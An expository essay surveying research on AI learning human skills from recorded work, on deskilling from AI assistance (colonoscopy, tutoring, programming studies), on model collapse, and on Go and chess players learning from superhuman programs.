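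Meta employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the tool would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It later suspended the program after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

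Both readings of Kissinger's phrase apply in this case. Meta collected the data to copy a skill, but the files were also detailed records of individual people, and those records were exposed despite a promise about their purpose.

### Bargaining power, consent and purpose

Recording a person's work can weaken their bargaining position. Suppose only one person understands a company's billing system, and the company would lose $1,000 a day if they left. That person can ask for a generous raise. If a model trained on their work could handle 70% of the problems, the company would lose only $300 a day and would have much less reason to agree.

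Refusing to be recorded may not help a worker. If 99 colleagues do the same job, their recordings probably contain most of the same skill, so the hundredth person's choice makes little difference. Paid demonstrations raise a similar problem. The former bankers agreed to work for OpenAI for pay, but bankers who were never asked may have to compete with the result. One person's consent also does not cover everyone in a recording, such as the customer in a support chat. These problems give workers a reason to negotiate over recording as a group, as Meta's staff in effect did.

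How much bargaining power workers lose depends on how well AI can copy their work. According to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring of 2026. It then considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%, but according to Stan's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026), it canceled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. This is one company's experience at one time, and agents are improving quickly.

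Another objection is that data leave out purposes that nobody measures. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist in Bussewitz's report, saw patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and often brought in interpreters for those who spoke little English. The employer tracked the number and length of appointments, and managers told Duong to spend less time with patients. The length of an appointment is easier to record than whether the patient understood how to take a new medicine.

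This objection applies more to scores than to recordings. A model trained to copy Duong's conversations would learn to take time over explanations, because Duong did, even if nobody had listed patience as a goal, while one trained to keep appointments short would learn to rush them. Much therefore depends on whether the developer trains the model to copy everything a good worker does or rewards it for a single number.

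### The customer-support study

The best evidence that recording a skill can help other workers comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large US software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT on the company's past chats, labeled by their results and whether the agent was a top performer.

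The agents got the assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because training sessions and licenses were limited. The researchers could therefore compare changes in the output of agents who got it with changes over the same months for agents without it. If one agent goes from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.4 after getting the assistant, while agents without it go from 1.7 to 1.8, the estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The actual estimate was also 0.3 an hour, an increase of 15%.

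The gains varied widely among agents. Output rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth and did not rise among the most skilled fifth. The most skilled agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. New agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who lacked it.

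Two other results suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' methods. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. When the assistant was out of service, agents who had used it still did better than before they got it, and the effect was greater for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. They had apparently learned something, but judging how AI affects people's skills in general requires other evidence.

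Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. A small pilot that gave the assistant to some agents at random had similar results, but only 22 agents received it. GPT had also already learned from a great deal of other people's writing, so it is hard to tell how much of the help came from the company's own experts.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that avoids the problem of selection, because the Chinese online retailer Alibaba assigned an AI assistant to its support agents at random. Chats became faster and ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents again gained the most. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back, possibly because the assistant disrupted how these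 agents handled several chats at once. An employer who looked only at average ratings would have missed both the unchanged rate of returning customers and the harm to the best agents' work.

There is a strong case for preserving expertise in this industry, where by some estimates 60% of agents leave their jobs each year and take what they have learned with them. It is harder to argue that the arrangement is fair. The agents received bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, so the assistant probably raised novices' pay more than that of the experts whose chats had trained it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, but they ask whether and how companies should compensate workers for the data used to train such systems.

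### A skill that nobody recorded

AlphaZero, Kissinger's most striking example of rapid mastery, does not fit this account. It surpassed human players by training only against itself, without turning any of their competence into data.

Training without human examples works only where a computer can score the result, as it can for games, formal proofs and, in part, software. No program can reliably score how well someone calms an angry customer or explains a diagnosis, so developers still need people to demonstrate or rate such skills.

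AlphaZero therefore limits the second reading of Kissinger's phrase, because machines do not always need human examples to master a skill. But it also makes the underlying worry worse. When a machine can learn without human examples, experts cannot stop it by withholding their data, and rules about consent or payment for data would not protect them. If Go professionals had refused to let anyone use their games, AlphaZero would still have learned exactly as it did.

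AlphaZero's designers chose winning as its only aim, so the complaint that AI reduces Go to winning has little to do with recording how people play. A program that copied human games would at least have picked up some of the players' style and habits.

### Does AI drain its own sources?

AI that depends on human examples may discourage people from producing them. Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, and its posts have been an important source of training data. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported in PNAS Nexus that activity on the site fell by about 25% relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. These included Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Experienced users cut back about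 as much as beginners, so ChatGPT was replacing more than simple questions.

If people write less, a growing share of new text comes from AI, and developers may train new models on it. Suppose 1% of experts solve a certain problem in an unusual way. A model reproduces this frequency exactly and generates 100 examples, which are used to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the unusual solution is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for what happens over many generations, as rare knowledge disappears first and errors build up.

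Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later one on text written by the model before it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

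That result points to the main reply. Developers do not normally throw away old data when they get new data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two policies. For a simple statistical model, they calculated how the error grows over n generations, with E as the error of the first model, which learned only from real data:

Replacing the data each time: n × E

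Keeping all the data: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is 10 times E under the first policy and at most about 1.55 times E under the second. Under the second policy, it never exceeds 1.65 times E, however long the process continues. Their experiments with language models also found that models collapsed when AI text replaced the real text, but not when AI text was added to it.

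So collapse is avoidable, and the worst fears about it are probably wrong. But keeping old data only preserves what people already knew. Stack Overflow's existing answers, for example, can't cover bugs in a programming tool released next year. AI can learn about the new tool by reading its manual or running its code, and it may also learn from programmers' conversations with chatbots. Those conversations belong to private companies, whereas anyone could read the answers on Stack Overflow.

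The customer-support company faced a small version of the same problem. Its best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more often, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions of the assistant may be worse at new problems if these agents stop contributing their own answers. The company could switch the assistant off for its best agents, who gained little from it, and pay them for the answers they write without it.

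## Do people lose skill when AI does the work?

Automation tends to leave people with the part of a job they practice least. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work but keep an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. These failures usually involve uncommon problems that take more skill than normal to handle, but the operator has had no routine work to stay in practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, experience that later operators would not have.

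Operators lose more skill as machines become more reliable, because they take over less often. If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 2,000 hours a year takes over about once every five years. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, the operator takes over about once in 50 years, which is longer than most careers. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

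Studies of airline pilots partly support the idea that people lose skill when automation does the work. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. But neither study followed pilots from before they had automation, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways.

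### Lost skill, missed learning and over-reliance

AI could affect people's skills in at least three ways. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. The third is over-reliance, a term *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) uses to mean following a model's advice when it is wrong.

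To detect deskilling or never-skilling, researchers have to take the AI away before testing people. They also need a control group that never had the AI, because skills also change for other reasons. As in the customer-support study, the effect of the AI is the AI group's change minus the control group's, but here all scores must come from unaided work. The table gives an invented example.

| | Before | After | Change |
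|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with AI | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Experts without AI | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Novices with AI | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Novices without AI | 20 | 70 | +50 |

The effect is −20 for both experts and novices. The experts lost skill, while the novices improved less than they would have without AI. A manager who looked only at the novices' own records would see steady progress. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of these harms because earlier assessments showed that the person was competent.

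Researchers measure over-reliance while people are using the AI, by including some wrong suggestions and counting how often people follow them. If a doctor judges certain cases correctly 80% of the time alone but only 50% of the time after a wrong suggestion, over-reliance lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on those cases. The doctor may not have lost any skill, and might return to 80% as soon as they stop using the tool.

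Records of ordinary work cannot separate these effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the data companies collect about AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

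### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most direct evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

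In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on and off automatically, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

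Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. Lower motivation and focus would explain how such experienced doctors could get worse within three months, although this would be a change of habit more than a loss of knowledge.

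The study had no control group of centers without AI, and the mix of patients changed during it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which raises the likelihood. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but did not know why doctors had ordered the colonoscopy for 37% of the patients.

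In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, detection with AI should therefore have been about 34% (28.4 × 1.2). The actual figure is much closer to a fifth above the new, lower rate without AI (22.4 × 1.2 ≈ 27%), so something reduced detection whether the AI was on or off. The doctors may have become less careful in general, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find.

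The fall also varied by the doctors' sex and by center. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's drop was small enough to be due to chance. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

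Critics have also objected that other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% was almost the same proportion as the drop in the main measure, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which doctors found just as often as before. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so a few rushed months could have produced the same result.

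Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation in a letter to the journal, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as seeing the whole bowel surface. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply to this and other letters, the researchers who ran the study said they designed it to generate hypotheses rather than to draw definitive conclusions.

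### Colonoscopy in Norway

A later trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
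|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Afterwards, their rate was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases ran from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% before AI to about 23%, a drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

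The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. It may also be that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the tool because it did not help them. The Norwegian trial had no control group either, and the inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average about 17 months after their first. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

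Other colonoscopy studies are more favorable to AI. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in procedures without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. Their study compared only six doctors, and neither study assigned doctors to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

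### A chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

Studies of learning are better controlled. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. It covered about 50 classrooms in three grades, with four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practiced problems on a topic and then took an exam without help.

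Classes were randomly assigned to practice without AI, with GPT Base (which resembled ordinary ChatGPT), or with GPT Tutor (which gave hints without revealing the answer). Both tools used GPT-4.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These changes are relative, so if students without AI scored 60 points on average, a score 17% lower would be about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and learned less from their practice. The lower scores reflect missed learning rather than lost skill, since the exam covered material that students were still studying.

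Students who practiced with GPT Tutor did about as well on the exam as students who practiced without AI. Whether GPT-4 harms learning therefore depends on how students use it during practice, and the harm from the plain chatbot was avoidable.

But the experiment does not prove that withholding answers prevented the harm. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions, while GPT Base, the plain chatbot, got about half of the problems wrong. Some students who used GPT Base may have done worse because they had practiced wrong methods. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test a chatbot that gives full and correct answers.

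The tutor did not improve learning either. Its users did far better than everyone else in practice but no better on the exam, which shows that a score achieved with AI is a poor measure of what a student has learned. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes this as part of a wider pattern, in which assistants that withhold answers can prevent losses but have not yet produced gains over working without AI.

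Some experiments with other kinds of help did find gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly. In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported that university physics students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active class on the same material. In both cases the designers decided in advance what help the learner would get, whereas a student with an ordinary chatbot can ask for the answer.

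### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested whether adults miss out on learning at work in the same way. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic fellowship program. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

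All participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and could use instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, about 15% of the total, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

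The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing errors in code. This fits what happened during the tasks, where the typical participant without AI had to resolve three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. If the result holds in real jobs, programmers who learn with AI will be weakest at the skill they most need for checking AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

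| How the participant used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
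| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The table is consistent with the idea that people who think about the work while using AI still learn from it. It is weak evidence that changing someone's habits would raise their score, because a group of two people is very small and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterwards. They had been told to finish quickly and did not need Trio for their jobs. So the study shows that AI users learned less in one session, but not that they would never acquire the skill. The effect could be larger with newer AI agents, which do more of the work without asking the user anything.

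In two early trials for the study, run on a different recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and used screen recordings to check for this. An online study without such checks might compare people who use AI openly with people who use it secretly, and so underestimate its effect.

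### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse without AI because they try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5, and then the researchers removed the AI without warning. Everyone was given three more problems to solve alone and could skip any of them. Pay did not depend on correct answers.

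In the first experiment, on fractions, former AI users solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group. This gap overstates the effect because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people with AI could pass that check using the AI's answers. Weaker participants therefore stayed in the AI group but were excluded from the control group.

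The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with former AI users at 71% and the control group at 77%. Former AI users skipped slightly more problems, but the difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, former AI users answered 76% of questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

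In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. People who had AI but did not use it solved 89%. Their higher score cannot come from using AI, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though an easy earlier test had shown no significant difference between the groups. The same kind of self-selection may explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, so the hint group's score does not show that hints are harmless.

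Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels like more effort after quick answers from AI, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. The control group had also just practiced on many similar problems, so the experiments show a mixture of lower effort and missed practice. They do not show whether either effect would last until the next day.

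Using AI can also give people a false idea of their own ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people did better while using AI than they did later without it. People who never asked for AI kept improving, so their earlier performance slightly underestimated their later performance.

### Brain recordings and essays

In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT published *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study of 54 people who wrote essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. For three sessions, one group of 18 used ChatGPT, a second group of 18 used a search engine, and a third group of 18 used neither. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched, so that those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

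The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. These users also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. The researchers called the result "cognitive debt" and said that the effects did not fully disappear when ChatGPT users wrote alone.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the data do not support such strong conclusions. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also note that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. With no correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 positive results even if ChatGPT had no effect.

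Weaker connectivity may reflect a different strategy or a shift in attention rather than less thinking. People who did not write a sentence themselves will find it harder to quote, whether or not their memory has changed.

Only the fourth session could show an effect that lasted after people stopped using ChatGPT, and it is the weakest part of the study. It had few participants, they wrote about familiar topics, and no comparison group kept using the same method. Kosmyna and colleagues also contradict themselves about which group quoted more accurately in that session. The first three sessions are better evidence, but they show only that people do less of the mental work of writing when ChatGPT does some of it.

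### Lasting effects and recovery

The studies differ in what they could have detected. In the table, "control group" means people who did the same work over the same period without AI.

| Study | Control group | When people worked without AI | Most it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Poland | No | On other days, while still using AI | A possible loss of skill |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | No | In the phase after AI use ended | No detectable loss |
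| School mathematics | Yes | Right after practice | Missed learning with the plain chatbot |
| Programming | Yes | Right after the tasks | Missed learning |
| Fractions and reading | Yes | Within minutes | Lower effort and less practice |
| Essays | Only in the first three sessions | In a later session | Lower effort while using ChatGPT |

The evidence for missed learning is stronger than the evidence for lost skill because it comes from randomized experiments, but most of these experiments tested people on the same day. One exception is a trial by André Barcaui, published in 2025, in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. No study in the table focused mainly on over-reliance, since none measured how people respond to deliberately wrong advice.

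The longer records are observational. *PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to teams in two elite competitions. Elite programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, or the competitions may select people who do. Without random assignment of AI use, the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

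A bigger gap in the research is whether people can regain lost skills. *AI as Teammate* calls the remedy for deskilling straightforward in principle, since people can resume the practice they had given up. None of the studies in the table tested this by finding a loss, restoring the practice and measuring the skill again. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it did not establish that the doctors had lost any skill. Relearning a skill may also be easier than learning it for the first time.

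Researchers could study both the loss and recovery of skill by randomly choosing which doctors get AI, regularly testing all of them without it, and then taking the AI away. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group at each stage. They would need more if doctors differ a lot from one another, but the Norwegian trial already included more than 5,000.

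## Can people learn from AI that surpasses them?

In an Atlantic essay, Kissinger asked whether AlphaGo's unprecedented moves were beyond the human brain, or whether people could learn them "now that they have been demonstrated by a new master". Go is a good test case because records of professional games date back decades, and researchers can use a stronger program to evaluate every move in them.

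### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested that players learn most from AI. For each move, they had KataGo, an open program that plays better than any person, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice. The quality of the player's move was

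DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player's move scores 97.

Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. The analysis adjusted for differences between players, so a new generation of stronger players cannot explain the rise. There was no controlled experiment in which only some professionals had access to AI, but a coincidence is unlikely after such a long period of little change.

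Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. They found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the collection and subtracted its number from 60, so a game that departs at move 10 scores 50. This score tends to fall over time because fewer openings remain untried, but it jumped after 2016.

The departing moves also improved. Before superhuman AI, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterward, other moves improved by 0.60 points and departing moves by 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.09, with departing moves still slightly worse on average. Each game has only one departing move, so these moves directly account for very little of the overall improvement. Shin and colleagues leave the question of whether novelty caused better play to future research, although their paper's title suggests that it did.

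### Did players only memorize?

A player could score higher just by memorizing a program's openings. Kissinger gave a related warning that people may lose the capacity for thought that makes them human if they mimic a machine's mathematical process or merely accept its results.

Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorized moves would not help:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved in much the same way.
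- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from all earlier ones, but quality also rose in moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. These replies had improved as well.
- They added 600,000 moves from AI games to the collection, dated just before superhuman AI appeared, so that copies of those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

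These tests are good, but they can miss some memorized moves. A player may have memorized a different program's choice, which would count as a departure from KataGo's. A board position that is new as a whole may also contain a corner pattern the player has memorized. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorization cannot be the sole explanation, and their results support that.

The timing of the improvement also suggests that players were not mainly copying moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. From March 2016, players could study AlphaGo's moves but not its evaluations of them. In October 2017, Leela Zero and other open programs began to show players the estimated chance of winning in any position and the program's reply to any alternative they wanted to try. Players'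 decisions improved meaningfully only then, although AlphaGo's published games had already given them plenty of moves to copy.

The 2020 paper concludes that explanations help people learn from AI. However, the open programs also gave players unlimited practice with immediate feedback, and players had by then already spent 19 months with AlphaGo's games. The data cannot separate these causes. The programs also remained opaque to the professionals, who learned by querying them many times. A player could see that a move lowered the chance of winning by four percentage points and what would probably follow, but not how the network's weights produced that estimate.

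*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that newer models can also justify their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up learning. Such explanations may leave out what influenced the model, as chains of thought often do. This matters less to a student of Go than to someone auditing the model, because advice that doesn't reflect the model's actual calculation can still be true of the game, and the student can test it on the board.

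### More complicated positions

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied the kinds of positions professionals were willing to play in games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo predict who would control each point on the board, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas shifted together. Repeating this many times gave them a table of how strongly the parts of the board affect one another.

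Their measure of "strategic tension" is the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many groups depend on one another. If two groups affect each other with a strength of 0.1 and a third affects neither and is unaffected by them, the tension is 0.1. If all three affect one another with that strength, the tension is 0.2, and a player can no longer settle one fight without changing the others.

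Go professionals since 2016 have sustained more tension in their games than their predecessors did, and come close to Leela Zero's level. Players would struggle to achieve this by reciting openings, because tension peaks in the middle of the game. But tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that programs such as Crazy Stone had appeared by then, but these could not yet beat professionals on equal terms, so players had less reason to learn from them. Something besides superhuman AI may have started the trend, although the trend was strongest from 2016 to 2019.

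Go players have learned to enter tense, complicated positions, but they still handle them worse than the tournament programs do. In balanced positions, people's error rates rise steadily through the late middle game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that links AI to convergence on fewer patterns, so professional Go may have become both better and more uniform.

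### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Go players had to work out for themselves what an AI's moves could teach them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside the model for concepts to teach. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had earlier found that the network represents many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that do not appear in human games.

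They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much like the features described earlier, and searched for it in four steps:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Playing these positions well probably requires something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences it rejected. They looked for a direction v that favored the preferred sequence at every step.
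3. They checked whether another AI could learn the concept. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
4. They checked for novelty by trying to rebuild the direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave a better match.

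The condition in step 2 is

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the activations for a position in the preferred sequence and z⁻ is those for the matching position in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose z⁺ is (0.8, 0.3) and z⁻ is (0.5, 0.9). The direction (1, 0) satisfies the condition, because 0.8 is greater than 0.5, but (0, 1) does not. The method favors directions that use few activations, to leave out irrelevant information.

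Step 3 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and step 4 removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000. These were new compared with a sample of human games, but some player may have had the same ideas before.

The students were four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, but do not say which results are whose. Each grandmaster solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

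| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

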